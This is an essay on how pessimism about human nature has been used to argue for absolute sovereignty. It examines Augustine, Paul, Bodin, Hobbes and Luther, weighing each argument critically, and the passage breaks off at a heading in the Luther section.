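# Pessimism about human nature as a case for absolute sovereignty

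## The argument from human wickedness to absolute rule

Pessimism about human nature is one of the oldest grounds for absolute sovereignty, meaning final authority that no subject or institution may lawfully judge, limit, punish or remove. The argument is that people are dangerous to one another, that only a power above them all can keep the peace, and that this power must therefore be beyond their control. The best-known versions come from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, the German reformer Martin Luther, the Savoyard diplomat Joseph de Maistre and the German jurist Carl Schmitt, each covered in his own section below. Other thinkers were just as pessimistic about people but concluded that nobody can safely hold such authority.

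These writers differ a great deal in theology and method, but the argument has a common skeleton:

1. People without a common power over them harm one another.
2. Only a coercive authority, one able to punish, can stop them.
3. That authority works only if no one may judge it.
4. What it may do to its subjects is less bad than its absence.

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies the premise that people without a common power harm one another, or that stopping the harm takes coercion. People who want courts and elections also want police. The disagreement is over the last two steps, neither of which follows from the first two. Even if people need a judge, it takes a further argument to show that the judge must be beyond judgement. That argument has to address the fact that rulers are people too, so if the premise is true of everyone, it is true of them. The last step compares two evils, so it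 depends at least partly on how badly rulers have behaved and how badly people have fared without them.

### Three versions of the premise

Writers who agree that people will harm one another often mean different things. Some mean that people are sinful and want the wrong things, including to dominate others and sometimes to ruin them for its own sake. Some mean only that people are self-interested and will harm others when it benefits them. Others mean that people are dangerous because no one can tell who is harmless, so even a decent person has reason to attack first.

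Suppose two farmers share a well, a week's ride from the nearest court. If they are sinful, one may poison it out of envy, even though there is enough water for both. If they are merely self-interested, neither poisons it, but in a dry month each tries to drain it before the other can. If both are decent men who would gladly share, but neither can be sure the other would, each may still sit up at night with a gun, and one may fire at a noise.

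A reliable fine would restrain the greedy farmer. The two frightened farmers might need only someone who could vouch for each to the other. Neither measure would do much about envy. Different evidence also bears on each claim. Proof that most people are kind would count heavily against the claim about sin but hardly at all against the claim about distrust, because the two frightened farmers were already kind.

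### Augustine and Paul

The claim about sin has the longest history in Europe, and Augustine, bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa in the early fifth century, is central to much of it. He did more than anyone to shape the idea of original sin, the Christian doctrine that every human being since the Fall (the first couple's disobedience in Eden) has a will bent towards evil. He discusses that first sin and its punishment in book 14 of *The City of God*, and the political consequences in book 19 (cited here from the Standard Ebooks edition). In book 19 he describes virtue as a war against one's own vices that even the wisest person never finishes in this life. He writes that the proud man apes God, hating to be one among equals under God's rule and trying to impose his own rule on them.

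Augustine also describes people's fear of one another in book 19 of the *City of God*. He argues that peace is a doubtful good because we do not know our friend's heart, and even if we knew it today, we could not know what it would be tomorrow. Secret treachery breaks up families, he says, and cities, being larger, are never free from the fear of insurrection and civil war.

Augustine accordingly expects little from politics. He argues that everyone wants peace, even robbers, who keep peace among themselves so that they can rob others more safely. A man who rules his household by anger and punishment also wants peace, on his own terms. If a city offered to serve him as his household does, he would come out of hiding and rule openly as a king, as greedy as before. Augustine still considers earthly peace a real good. Christians, whom he pictures as pilgrims in a foreign city, need it as long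 as mortal life lasts, so they obey the laws that secure it, except those that hinder the worship of God. When the earthly city required them to honour many gods, they refused and endured the persecution that followed.

Augustine did not think that one man's rule over another belonged to the original order of creation. God gave human beings dominion over the animals, and the first righteous men were shepherds of cattle rather than kings of men. He thought servitude began as a punishment for sin and helps preserve an order that sin would otherwise destroy. The chapter is about slavery, so reading it as a general doctrine that government is a remedy for sin stretches the text somewhat. The remark about kings gives that reading some support, as does Augustine's expectation that every human power will end once unrighteousness has passed away.

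Augustine also comes close to saying that people must put up with the harm authority does. A judge cannot see into the conscience of the accused, so he has him tortured to find out whether he is guilty. An innocent man may confess because he cannot bear any more, and be executed for it. Augustine says a wise man will still agree to be a judge, because human society compels him, though he would do well to beg God for deliverance from such necessities. Augustine thus excuses a great deal of harm for the sake of order, but he gives no reason why the judge should be exempt from judgment, and his example of the robber who becomes a king is a reason to want someone who can judge rulers.

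Christian writers drew the duty not to resist rulers from the apostle Paul's letter to the Christians of Rome, written in the first century under pagan emperors. In the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' text of *Romans* (13:1–7), Paul argues that all authority comes from God and that God has established the authorities that exist, so whoever resists them opposes what God has appointed. The ruler bears the sword as God's servant, to punish those who do evil. Christians therefore owe obedience for the sake of conscience as well as from fear of punishment, and they owe taxes for the same reason.

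Paul gives a reason that fear of one's neighbours cannot for denying subjects the right to take authority back. He says it comes from God, so they never had it to give. But he describes a ruler who frightens wrongdoers and approves of good conduct, and does not discuss one who does the reverse. The bishops' commentary adds one limit, that Caesar has no claim to obedience that would nullify God's prior claim on the believer.

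In *Homily XXIII* on Romans, a late fourth-century sermon, John Chrysostom argued that God ordained that there should be rulers but did not choose each one, much as God ordained marriage without personally joining every couple. His reason is close to the premise that people are wicked. Equality of honour often leads to fighting, he said, so God arranged people into rulers and ruled, and without rulers the more powerful would devour the weaker. He answered objections about rulers who abuse the office by pointing to the good order in the institution.

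The distinction between the office and its holder can support resistance as well as obedience, so Romans 13 did not settle whether subjects may judge a ruler. If God ordained the office but left open who fills it, removing a vicious ruler need not undo anything God ordained. Chrysostom does not take this step, but others were willing to. The encyclopedia article *Tyranny, Theory of* recounts that in 1556 John Ponet, an English bishop in exile from the Catholic queen Mary I, argued that it is lawful to depose and kill an evil governor.

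### What Bodin meant by absolute

Twenty years after Ponet, the French lawyer Jean Bodin tried to settle the question by defining sovereignty in his *Six Books of the Commonwealth*. The book appeared in 1576, during the wars between French Catholics and the Protestants known as Huguenots. After the St Bartholomew's Day Massacre of 1572, Huguenots claimed a right to take up arms against a tyrant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin* presents the *Six Books* as partly an answer to them, because Bodin thought such doctrines made obedient subjects revolt.

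In *The Final End of the Well-ordered Commonwealth*, the first of the six books, Bodin writes that before the state existed, ambition, avarice and the passion for vengeance led the heads of families to take up arms against one another. The winners went on obeying the captain who had led them, and the losers became slaves. He rejects the view that people chose their first kings because those kings were just.

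Bodin defines sovereignty as the "absolute and perpetual power vested in a commonwealth". He uses "perpetual" to mean that the holder has the power outright and at least for life. A Roman dictator could do almost anything for a fixed term, but he then became a subject again, so he had only been looking after a power that belonged to someone else. Bodin uses "absolute" to mean that the sovereign takes orders from nobody and makes law for everybody, with or without their consent. The sovereign is not bound by his own laws either, since no one can bind himself in a matter that depends on his own will. The Estates, the assemblies of clergy, nobles and commoners, may petition a king of France but not command him.

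The laws of God and nature do bind Bodin's king, as does any just covenant he makes with his subjects, and he may not tax them at will or take their property without good cause. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects to historians who call Bodin a theorist of absolutism, a word that dates from the nineteenth century. The objection is fair as a point about what a king may rightly do. It matters less for the four-step argument, which depends on who may stop him, because Bodin gives nobody in the realm the power to enforce the limits and leaves the king to answer for them to God.

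Bodin distinguishes absolute sovereignty from tyranny, which is a way of ruling. In the second book, *Of the Different Kinds of Commonwealth*, he says that a king and a tyrant can hold the same sovereign power. The king obeys the laws of nature and leaves his subjects their liberty and property, while the tyrant treats free people as slaves and their goods as his own. Severity alone does not make a ruler a tyrant, and Bodin thinks tyranny is always a matter of degree.

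Absolute sovereignty is different from totalitarian control, in which the state directs family, work and private life. Bodin builds his commonwealth out of families and attacks Plato's plan to hold everything in common, on the ground that nothing can be public unless something is private. The two are easy to confuse because "absolute" can also describe the range of matters a ruler governs, as it does in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*. In the four-step argument, "absolute" means that nobody can overrule the ruler. A sovereign who leaves people alone is still absolute if nobody could lawfully object when he chose to interfere.

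The sovereign also does not have to be a monarch, since an assembly that no one can overrule is just as absolute. Bodin preferred monarchy, but he sorted states by whether one person, a minority or the majority holds sovereign power. He placed it with the people in republican Rome and with the nobles of the Great Council in Venice. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has him requiring a single individual at one point, but his second book contradicts this and the entry later corrects it.) In 1603 the German jurist Johannes Althusius adopted Bodin's definition but located sovereignty permanently in the whole community, according to the encyclopedia article *Sovereignty, Theory of*.

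Bodin rejects any division of sovereignty. Suppose the nobles made the laws, the people controlled spending and a prince was the last court of appeal. Each could forbid what the others ordered, and they could find out who was in charge only by fighting. He points to Denmark, which by his account had no secure peace after its king had to share power with the nobility. This is an early form of the regress argument, that whoever can limit a ruler is the real ruler (see "Does order need one final authority that no one can judge?").

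Bodin therefore holds that subjects may not try or attack a true sovereign even if he has committed "all the evil, impious, and cruel deeds imaginable". They have no jurisdiction over him, because every magistrate in the realm gets his power from the sovereign. Bodin also makes a practical argument that if people were allowed to kill tyrants, they would see tyrants everywhere and good princes would never be safe. Any king who raised taxes would look like a tyrant to those who paid them. This is a serious objection to letting private individuals judge the king, but a much weaker one to letting a regular court or parliament do so. Bodin himself accepts that the Diet, the governing assembly of the German Empire, lawfully deposed two emperors. He explains that in Germany the Diet was sovereign and the emperor only its first magistrate.

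He argues that a feeble ruler is worse than a harsh one, because a foolishly mild prince lets flatterers and criminals do as they please, and his people then suffer ten thousand tyrants instead of one. As evidence, he contrasts France's misery under Charles the Simple with its prosperity under Francis I, who grew so haughty with age that nobody dared ask him for anything. Two reigns picked for their contrast are weak evidence, and the comparison leaves out the condition most relevant to the four-step argument, which is having no ruler at all.

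Bodin allows subjects to refuse a command that breaks the law of God or nature, and then to flee, hide or die. He lets a foreign prince make war on a tyrant to rescue an oppressed people, and even thinks it honourable for that prince to punish a captured tyrant as a murderer or a robber. He therefore accepts that a tyrant can deserve punishment, and denies only the tyrant's own subjects the right to inflict it.

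## Hobbes: mutual distrust and a sovereign no subject may judge

Bodin's king answered only to God. Thomas Hobbes defended a sovereign just as absolute, but he derived the sovereign's power from people's fear of one another and used scripture mainly to confirm the result. He published his best-known political book, *Leviathan*, in 1651, after a civil war whose victors executed King Charles I and abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords. According to the editor of a Hanover College selection from the book, Hobbes blamed the war on Puritan leaders who thought their own judgement superior to other people's and brought down a legitimate government in the name of conscience.

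### Equality and the three causes of quarrel

Hobbes begins with the state of nature, in which people have no common power over them. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he argues that people in this condition are roughly equal. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, because prudence is only experience, which everyone gains with time. People may find this hard to believe, he says, because nearly everyone thinks himself wiser than the crowd. Hobbes takes this as evidence of equality, since he thinks the best sign that something is evenly distributed is that everyone is content with his share.

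Equality means that no one can overpower all the rest permanently. If someone could, the others would submit and the fighting would stop. Instead, everyone has some hope of getting what he wants, so two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. A man who plants a field and builds a house can expect others to band together and take them, and perhaps his life too. The new owners then face the same danger from the next band.

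Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. People attack for gain out of competition, and for safety out of distrust, which he calls "diffidence". They also attack for glory, to protect their reputation, often over trifles such as a smile or a difference of opinion.

Hobbes calls the result of mutual distrust a war of everyone against everyone. He defines war as a known readiness to fight while nobody has any assurance to the contrary, even if no one is fighting at the moment, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than one or two showers. Much of the damage comes from this uncertainty, because people do not farm, build or trade by sea if they cannot count on keeping the proceeds. Their life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

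Hobbes admits that the whole world was probably never in this state at once. He points to parts of America, where he believed people had no government beyond small families, but he doesn't describe these places in any detail. He also points to the way people live once a civil war has started, and to kings, who face each other like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies. The example of kings is awkward for him because he concedes that their hostility does not produce the same misery, since they keep their subjects at work. Having no common power is therefore not enough to make life wretched. It also matters how easily one side can destroy the other, and a kingdom is harder to destroy than a man, who is defenceless when he sleeps.

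Hobbes's most persuasive evidence comes from everyday precautions. A man arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night and even locks his chests against his own household, all in a country with laws and officers to enforce them. Hobbes asks whether such a man accuses mankind by his actions as much as Hobbes does by his words. The locks show only that people think a few of their neighbours might rob them, but Hobbes's argument does not require that most would.

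### A milder premise than its reputation

In the dedication of *De Cive* ("On the Citizen"), an earlier book that came out in English in the same year as *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that man is a kind of god to man and also a wolf to man. He thinks the first is true among citizens and the second among cities. Readers often summarise him with the wolf saying alone, and he has a reputation for thinking people vicious.

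In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that the desires and other passions are "in themselves no sin". The actions that come from them are no sin either, until people know a law that forbids them, and there can be no law until people agree on who is to make it. Augustine, by contrast, held that the will itself has been bent towards evil since the Fall.

In the preface to *De Cive*, Hobbes explains most clearly how little he is assuming. Some readers had objected that his principle would make all men wicked, and wicked by nature. Hobbes replies that we must accept the first claim, since scripture says so, but that the second is impious and does not follow from his principle. Even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, we could not tell them apart, so even the most honest people would have to suspect others, guard against them and try to master them first. He compares natural passions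 with those of small children, who cry and hit their parents when they do not get what they want. He says a wicked man is almost the same as a child grown strong, but nobody calls the children wicked, because they can do no harm and do not yet have the use of reason.

So of the three versions of the premise, Hobbes relies most on the one about distrust. The two decent farmers who sat up at night with their guns would fit his argument.

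Hobbes is darker in chapter 17 of *Leviathan. The Second Part*, where he asks why people cannot live together without government as bees and ants do. Part of his answer is that people compete for honour, and that man, who enjoys comparing himself with others, "can relish nothing but what is eminent". He adds that many think they could govern better than their rulers, and that some are skilled at making good look evil and evil look good. People are most troublesome when they are most at ease, because then they have leisure to show off their wisdom. Micieli (2002), in *El pesimismo antropológico y la fundamentación de la teoría del Estado*, goes further and reads every passion in Hobbes as a form of egoism, an unending thirst for more power. Yet Micieli denies that this makes people evil by nature, since on Hobbes's account nothing is just or unjust until there is a law. Hobbes's darker passages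 explain why some people will always be aggressors, though the number of aggressors matters much less than one would expect.

### When peaceable people strike first

Hobbes calls the reasonable response to distrust "anticipation". In chapter 13 he argues that the best way for anyone to be safe is to master as many others as he can, by force or trickery, until no one is strong enough to threaten him. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would be glad to live quietly within modest bounds, but they could not survive for long by defence alone, so they have to expand too.

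Hobbes gives no numbers, but some invented ones show how his argument works. Suppose a woman must decide tonight whether to attack her neighbour or wait. If she attacks first, she suffers 10 units of harm, counting both risk and injury. If she waits, she suffers 100 units if he attacks and none if he doesn't. If the chance that he attacks is *p*, waiting does her 100*p* units of harm on average, so attacking is less harmful to her whenever *p* is above 10%.

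Suppose that 5% of people are aggressors who will attack whatever happens. If they were the only danger, her expected loss from waiting would be 5, against 10 from attacking, so she would wait. But if 10% of the other 95% attack out of fear, the chance of an attack rises by 9.5 percentage points to 14.5%. Her expected loss from waiting is now 14.5, so she attacks, although she wants nothing her neighbour has. If every other peaceable person makes the same calculation, they all attack too, and the chance of being attacked rises to 100%, so everyone who feared an attack was right to fear it.

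The outcome depends on a small difference in what people expect. With 5% aggressors, peace holds as long as no more than about 5.3% of peaceable people attack from fear, because the total chance of attack then stays at or below 10%. The same people could settle into either a peace in which only the aggressors attack or a war in which everyone does. This fits Hobbes's definition of war as a lack of assurance rather than actual fighting.

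In the same example, suppose a common power reliably imposes a further loss of 10 on anyone who attacks first. Attacking first then means a loss of 20, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being attacked is above 20%. At 14.5%, the frightened people do better to wait, and once they do, the chance falls back to 5%. The penalty can therefore work without deterring any aggressors, because it gives everyone else less reason to fear each other.

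The argument from mutual distrust is a strong one for having some coercive authority, and it does not need a low view of human character. But it does not show that nobody may judge that authority. A penalty reassures people just as well if a court can dismiss the officer who collects it, provided he still collects it reliably. Hobbes therefore needs a further argument that an enforcer whom someone can judge will be unreliable.

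The result also depends on the numbers. A wall that cut the loss from being attacked to 50 would raise the threshold to 20%, as the penalty did. If attacking first meant a loss of 50 and being attacked still meant a loss of 100, nobody would attack out of fear until the danger of attack reached 50%. Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest in effect gives a reason to think that surprise is a large advantage, but he never tries to measure that advantage. The example leaves out repeated dealings too. Neighbours who expect to meet every day for thirty years can build trust or threaten to retaliate, and either would make a first strike less attractive.

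Hobbes doubts that people could protect themselves by forming small groups. In chapter 17 he argues that between small groups, a few extra men are enough to decide a fight, which encourages invasion. A large crowd also fails if its members each follow their own judgement, because they will get in each other's way against an enemy and fight each other once the enemy has gone. Accepting a single commander for one battle or one war is not enough either. People want security for their whole lives, so the common power has to last.

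### How subjects make a sovereign

People leave the state of nature by agreement, but Hobbes argues that agreement alone is not enough. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts* (chapter 14 of *Leviathan*), he defines the right of nature as each person's liberty to use his own power as he thinks best to stay alive. Since almost anything might help him do that, everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies. These rights are only liberties, so they give nobody else a duty not to interfere.

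Hobbes thinks people have reason to seek peace where they have some hope of it, and to give up their right to everything when others are willing to do the same. But if two people who distrust each other make a bargain, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and may be handing himself to an enemy. Hobbes thinks any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void, and he writes that covenants "without the sword, are but words". In chapter 15, in the Hanover selection from Hobbes, he adds that a man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself a prey to others.

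So people have to put someone in power who can compel them by force. In chapter 17 Hobbes imagines each person telling every other that he gives up his right to govern himself to a certain man or assembly, and authorizes all its actions, on condition that the other does the same. To authorize someone is to let him act in your name, so that his actions count as yours. That man or assembly becomes the sovereign, and everyone else is a subject.

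In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes argues that the subjects covenant with each other but the sovereign makes no covenant with them. No subject can therefore claim that the sovereign broke a covenant and so released him from obedience. The sovereign could not have covenanted with the people as a single party, because they are not one person until they have a sovereign to represent them. If he had made a separate covenant with each of them, those covenants would lapse as soon as he took power, because any act they called a breach would be done in their own names.

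It also follows that a subject who complains of injury from the sovereign is complaining of something he did himself, and that subjects who punished their sovereign would be punishing someone else for their own actions. Hobbes allows that the sovereign can commit "iniquity" by breaking the law of nature, which wrongs God, but not injustice towards a subject. His example in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, is the biblical King David, who had his innocent soldier Uriah killed. David wronged God, who had forbidden it, but not Uriah, because Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased.

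It is hard to believe that a sensible person would agree to be the author of everything a sovereign does. A merchant can authorize an agent to sell his wool but not his house, and if the agent sells the house, the merchant is not the author of the sale. Hobbes's formula in chapter 17 has a phrase that looks like a similar limit, since it makes subjects authors of what the sovereign does in matters of "the common peace and safety". It is not obvious why they could not disown everything else.

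Hobbes's best answer is practical. A merchant who says that his agent exceeded his instructions can go to court. If some subjects said that the sovereign had exceeded his instructions, and he or other subjects denied it, no judge could decide between them and everyone would go back to fighting. The idea of authorization therefore contributes less than it appears to. It shows only how people could give someone unlimited authority without contradicting themselves. They have to do so because no one could judge whether a sovereign had kept to the terms of a limited grant. Hobbes develops this point into the claim that limited sovereignty is impossible (see "Does order need one final authority that no one can judge?").

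The consent Hobbes requires is also rather weak. People who voted against the chosen sovereign must accept him, and people who were never consulted must submit or stay in a state of war, in which anyone may kill them without injustice. In chapter 20 Hobbes says that a conqueror has the same rights as a sovereign whom the people chose, provided that the conquered promised obedience to save their lives. He counts a promise made out of fear as binding, since people who set up a sovereign by agreement also act out of fear, though of each other. He likewise holds that a prisoner of war who promises a ransom must pay it.

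Stanton (2011), in *Hobbes and Schmitt*, observes that in some of these passages subjection seems to matter more than consent, while in others Hobbes insists that nobody has any obligation that does not arise from an act of his own. Choosing obedience over death is an act, but it tells us little about whether the ruler deserves obedience. The case for obedience then depends mainly on the benefits of peace, which would be the same if nobody had promised anything.

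### The sovereign's rights

In chapter 18 Hobbes derives the sovereign's other powers from the principle that whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means. The end is peace and defence, and the sovereign decides what they require. The main rights are these:

- to judge which opinions and doctrines threaten peace, who may speak to crowds, and who examines books before publication
- to make the rules of property and to lay down by law what counts as good, evil, lawful and unlawful
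- to decide every dispute about law or fact
- to make war and peace, command the army and raise the taxes to pay for it
- to choose all counsellors, ministers, magistrates and officers
- to reward, punish and grant honours

Hobbes argues that these rights belong together. A ruler who gave up control of the army could not enforce the decisions of his courts, and one who gave up the power to tax could not pay the army. He thought England would never have fallen into civil war if most people had not first come to believe that these powers were divided among the King, the Lords and the Commons.

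The right to judge doctrines is the most far-reaching, and it follows fairly directly from the argument about distrust. People act on their opinions, so to keep the peace a sovereign must manage what they believe about him and about each other. In chapter 29 Hobbes lists the doctrines he considers poisonous to a state. One is that every private person may judge which actions are good and evil. Another is that it is a sin to act against one's conscience. Hobbes rejects this for people living under a law, because conscience is only private judgement and can be mistaken. He also blames the Greek and Roman histories, whose effect he compares to the bite of a mad dog, because young men learn from them that it is admirable to kill a king if they first call him a tyrant.

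Hobbes also argues that censoring doctrines for the sake of peace cannot conflict with truth, because no doctrine contrary to peace can be true. This argument is weak, since an accurate report that the army has not been paid for six months might cause a mutiny. He would do better to admit that the sovereign will sometimes suppress the truth and to say that peace justifies this.

Hobbes did not expect the sovereign to direct every part of life. He points out in chapter 21 that no state could make enough rules to cover everything people do. Where the law is silent, subjects may buy and sell, choose where to live, what to eat and what trade to follow, and bring up their children as they think fit. But they have these liberties only as long as the sovereign makes no rule against them.

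### The inconveniences of absolute power

At the end of chapter 18, Hobbes raises the objection that subjects must be miserable if they are exposed to "the lusts, and other irregular passions" of people with unlimited power. Without claiming that rulers will be good, he replies that human life always has some inconvenience, and that the worst any form of government can do to the people in general is hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war or of life without any master. He makes the same reply in chapter 20, where he grants that people can imagine many bad consequences of such power but says that perpetual war is much worse.

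Hobbes also thinks that subjects exaggerate what they suffer. Passion and self-love magnify every small tax into a great injury, he argues, and most people lack the moral and political knowledge to foresee the disasters the tax is meant to prevent. He adds that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, and that a monarch's private interest matches the public's (see "Which is more dangerous, weak government or unchecked government?").

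If the only choice were between an absolute ruler and endless civil war, many people would agree with Hobbes. But a parliament or a court with power over the king is a third option, and Hobbes has to show that it usually ends in civil war. His main evidence is what had just happened in England. Also, because his test concerns "the people in general", a ruler who destroyed a small group of his subjects but left most of them in peace could easily pass it.

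Hobbes is also inconsistent about history. When critics ask where subjects have ever acknowledged a power as great as the one he describes, he asks what kingdom has ever been free of sedition for long, and says that in the states that lasted, subjects never disputed the sovereign's power. He then says that arguments from practice prove nothing, since even if people everywhere built their houses on sand, it would not follow that they should. That may be right, but it would apply equally to his own examples.

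The reasoning in *De Cive* has a more serious problem. Hobbes says we must suspect everyone because we cannot tell the wicked from the righteous, but we cannot tell them apart when we choose a sovereign either. A neighbour who might attack at night can do limited harm and has reason to fear being caught, while a sovereign commands an army and no one may lawfully punish him. Hobbes accepts that risk because he thinks the risk of having no sovereign is greater. The claim about distrust cannot settle which risk is greater, since it is a reason for caution in both cases.

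### What subjects keep

Hobbes thinks there are some rights people cannot give up to the sovereign. In chapter 14 he argues that whenever someone gives up a right voluntarily, he does it for some good to himself, and people give up their natural right in order to stay alive. Nobody can therefore be taken to have given up the right to resist someone who is trying to kill, wound or imprison him, even if he seems to say so. A man can promise "Unless I do so, or so, kill me", but he cannot promise not to resist when the killers come. As evidence that everyone knows this, Hobbes points out that officers take criminals to execution under armed guard, even though the criminals consented to the law that condemned them.

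*Of the Liberty of Subjects* sets out the liberties that Hobbes thinks subjects keep under a sovereign. A subject may refuse an order to kill or injure himself, or to go without food, air or medicine, even if he was justly condemned. He need not confess to a crime unless he is assured of a pardon. A man ordered to fight may often refuse without injustice, for instance if he sends a capable substitute, and Hobbes makes some allowance for natural timidity. But anyone who enlists or takes the pay can no longer use timidity as an excuse, and everyone must fight when the country needs all who can bear arms. A subject may also sue the sovereign over a debt or land, before judges appointed by the sovereign, as long as the sovereign is claiming under an existing law and not simply by virtue of his power.

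Hobbes says subjects may not use force against the state to defend someone else, whether that person is guilty or innocent, because such a liberty would take away the sovereign's means of protecting anybody.

In Hobbes, the sovereign's right to punish is compatible with the subject's right to resist punishment. The Pomona College course notes *Liberty of Subjects* set out the apparent contradiction as three claims: the sovereign has the right to punish, subjects have the right to resist punishment, and subjects nonetheless allow the sovereign to punish them. These claims are consistent because a right in Hobbes can be a bare liberty, which gives others no duty to respect it. Two runners have this kind of liberty to win the same race, and when a condemned man struggles with the executioner, neither wrongs the other.

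Hobbes's right of self-defence differs from the right of resistance that the Huguenots claimed, which required someone to judge that the ruler had become a tyrant. Hobbes gives self-defence to the guilty as well as the innocent, so a subject can use it without judging the ruler.

Hobbes also says that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them, because protection is the purpose of obedience and no covenant can remove a person's right to protect himself when nobody else can. A subject captured in war may promise to obey the enemy in return for his life and liberty, and then becomes the enemy's subject. If his captor keeps him in chains, he has promised nothing and may escape by any means he can.

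This mattered in England in 1651, where people who had been loyal to the king had to decide whether to obey the government that had executed him. Hobbes took up the question in the "Review, and Conclusion" at the end of *Leviathan*. Brito Vieira, in a symposium on the Clarendon edition of the book, agrees with scholars who read it as an application of his existing theory rather than a radical departure, because he had always held that protection was government's main purpose. The exchange of protection for obedience is also the part of Hobbes's thought that Carl Schmitt valued most (see "Schmitt: the dangerous human being and the ruler who decides the exception").

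### Bramhall's objection

Some royalists thought that these exceptions ruined the whole doctrine. John Bramhall, an exiled bishop of the Church of Ireland, attacked Hobbes in *The Catching of Leviathan*. Jackson (2009), in *Castigations of Hobbes's Animadversions and The Catching of Leviathan, 1657–1658*, treats this work as part of a long and bad-tempered quarrel between the two men. Bramhall called *Leviathan* a "rebel's catechism", a handbook for teaching rebellion. The label is surprising because, as Sreedhar (2011) notes in *Is Leviathan a "rebel's catechism"?*, Hobbes on a natural reading is a man of extremes, whose sovereign has absolute authority.

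The charge has some basis in chapter 21, where Hobbes imagines a large number of people who have already resisted the sovereign unjustly, or committed some other crime for which each expects to die. He says they may certainly join together and defend one another. They did wrong when they first took up arms, but they do no further wrong if they keep fighting only to save their lives. A rebel who read this would have a reason to keep fighting once he expected to be executed.

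Hobbes wrote a long answer to Bramhall about ten years later, which *Baiting the Bear* places in a burst of writing between 1667 and 1671, when he was around eighty. *Leviathan* already contains several replies. Starting a rebellion is still unjust. If the sovereign offers a pardon, those who receive the offer can no longer plead self-defence, and they act unlawfully if they still help the others fight. The rebels' liberties also don't limit what the sovereign may do to them. At the end of chapter 28, Hobbes says that people who deliberately reject the state's authority have returned to a state of war and suffer as enemies, not as subjects. He adds that the sovereign's vengeance may lawfully extend even to their descendants.

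He could also say that if people facing death will fight regardless of what they have promised, a stricter rule forbidding them to fight makes no ruler safer. He could answer that letting obedience end with protection encourages nobody to overthrow a sovereign who still protects his subjects, since it applies only once he can no longer do so.

These replies deal fairly well with the charge that Hobbes encourages people to start rebellions, but they work less well for rebellions that have already begun. The pardon is supposed to end the fighting, but on Hobbes's own theory the sovereign can do no injustice to a subject. If the rebels lay down their arms and he hangs them anyway, they have no grounds for complaint. They therefore have good reason to distrust the offer, and Hobbes himself argues that distrust leads people to fight. A king whom a higher court could hold to his word might find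 it easier to get rebels to surrender.

Morgan (1982), in *Hobbes and the Right of Self-Defence*, examines three appeals Hobbes makes, to gallantry, reasonableness and theology, to persuade individuals to use this right with caution, and argues that all of them fail. Ulrich Steinvorth, whom Stanton discusses, thinks the theory has an "uneasy imbalance", because the principle that gives the sovereign absolute power also gives everyone rights that nothing can take away. Stanton replies that Steinvorth finds this tension because he assumes from the start that authority and freedom must conflict. Stanton is right that the two are logically compatible if rights are only liberties, but a state based on them could still be easy to bring down.

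The biggest difficulty is who decides when protection has ended. It cannot be the sovereign, since no ruler is likely to announce that his subjects are free to leave him. Each subject must therefore decide for himself, which brings back the private judgement that Hobbes calls a poison in chapter 29. Suppose a ruler can defend a town only if at least 60 of its 100 households pay their taxes and bear arms. If 30 households wrongly decide that he can no longer protect them and stop contributing, he can still protect everyone, and they have broken their duty. If 41 stop, he can protect nobody, and all 100 are free to look for another master. A household that expects 41 others to leave has good reason to leave too, however good the ruler is, so the fear that the sovereign was meant to calm can also bring him down.

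## Luther: two kingdoms, the sword and the duty to suffer wrong

Hobbes held that subjects no longer owed obedience to a ruler who could not protect them. Martin Luther, writing more than a century earlier, allowed no such exception, although he thought worse of rulers than Hobbes did. He set out his view in *Temporal Authority* (1523), which he addressed to Duke John of Saxony. The pope had excommunicated him two years earlier, and the rulers of Meissen, Bavaria and Brandenburg had since ordered their subjects to hand in all copies of his new German translation of the New Testament. Luther thought that princes wrongly believed they could command whatever they pleased, and that their subjects wrongly believed they had to obey all of it.

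### Wolves and sheep in one fold

Luther divides people into true Christians, who belong to the kingdom of God, and everyone else, who belongs to the kingdom of the world. The Holy Spirit has changed true Christians so thoroughly that they wrong nobody and cheerfully bear the wrongs that others do them. They no more need law than an apple tree needs a book telling it to bear apples and not thorns. If everyone were like this, princes and courts would be unnecessary. But Luther thinks there is scarcely one true Christian among thousands, and that even most of the baptised belong to the kingdom of the world.

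Luther therefore holds that God governs in two ways, a distinction now known as his doctrine of two kingdoms. God rules believers through the gospel, and everyone else through law and "the sword", Luther's term for coercive power of every kind, from the hangman to the army. Only the gospel makes people righteous, but it cannot keep order among those who ignore it, so the sword does that. Where the sword rules alone, Luther expects only hypocrisy.

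Luther argues that even a Christian country needs force, though some people were already saying it could do without. He compares anyone who tried to rule a country by the gospel to a shepherd who put wolves, lions, eagles and sheep in one fold, told them to be good to one another and pointed out that there was plenty of food. The sheep would keep the peace, but they would not live long, and the beasts would kill one another too.

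Luther's wolves have plenty of food, so he is not blaming scarcity for their violence. They resemble the farmer who poisons the shared well out of envy. Chains stop them from biting but don't reduce their desire to bite, so Luther cannot imagine a time when anyone could safely remove the chains.

Luther argues that the few real Christians should obey secular power, even though they don't need it themselves, because their neighbours do. They pay taxes and honour the ruler for other people's sake, much as someone visits the sick without expecting to get well by it. If a town is short of hangmen, constables or judges, Luther says, a qualified Christian should apply for the post. He must suffer any wrong done to him personally, but as an officeholder he should not tolerate wrongs done to others. This rule later caused Luther trouble, because a prince also holds an office, and his people may need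 protection from the emperor.

### Orders a subject must refuse

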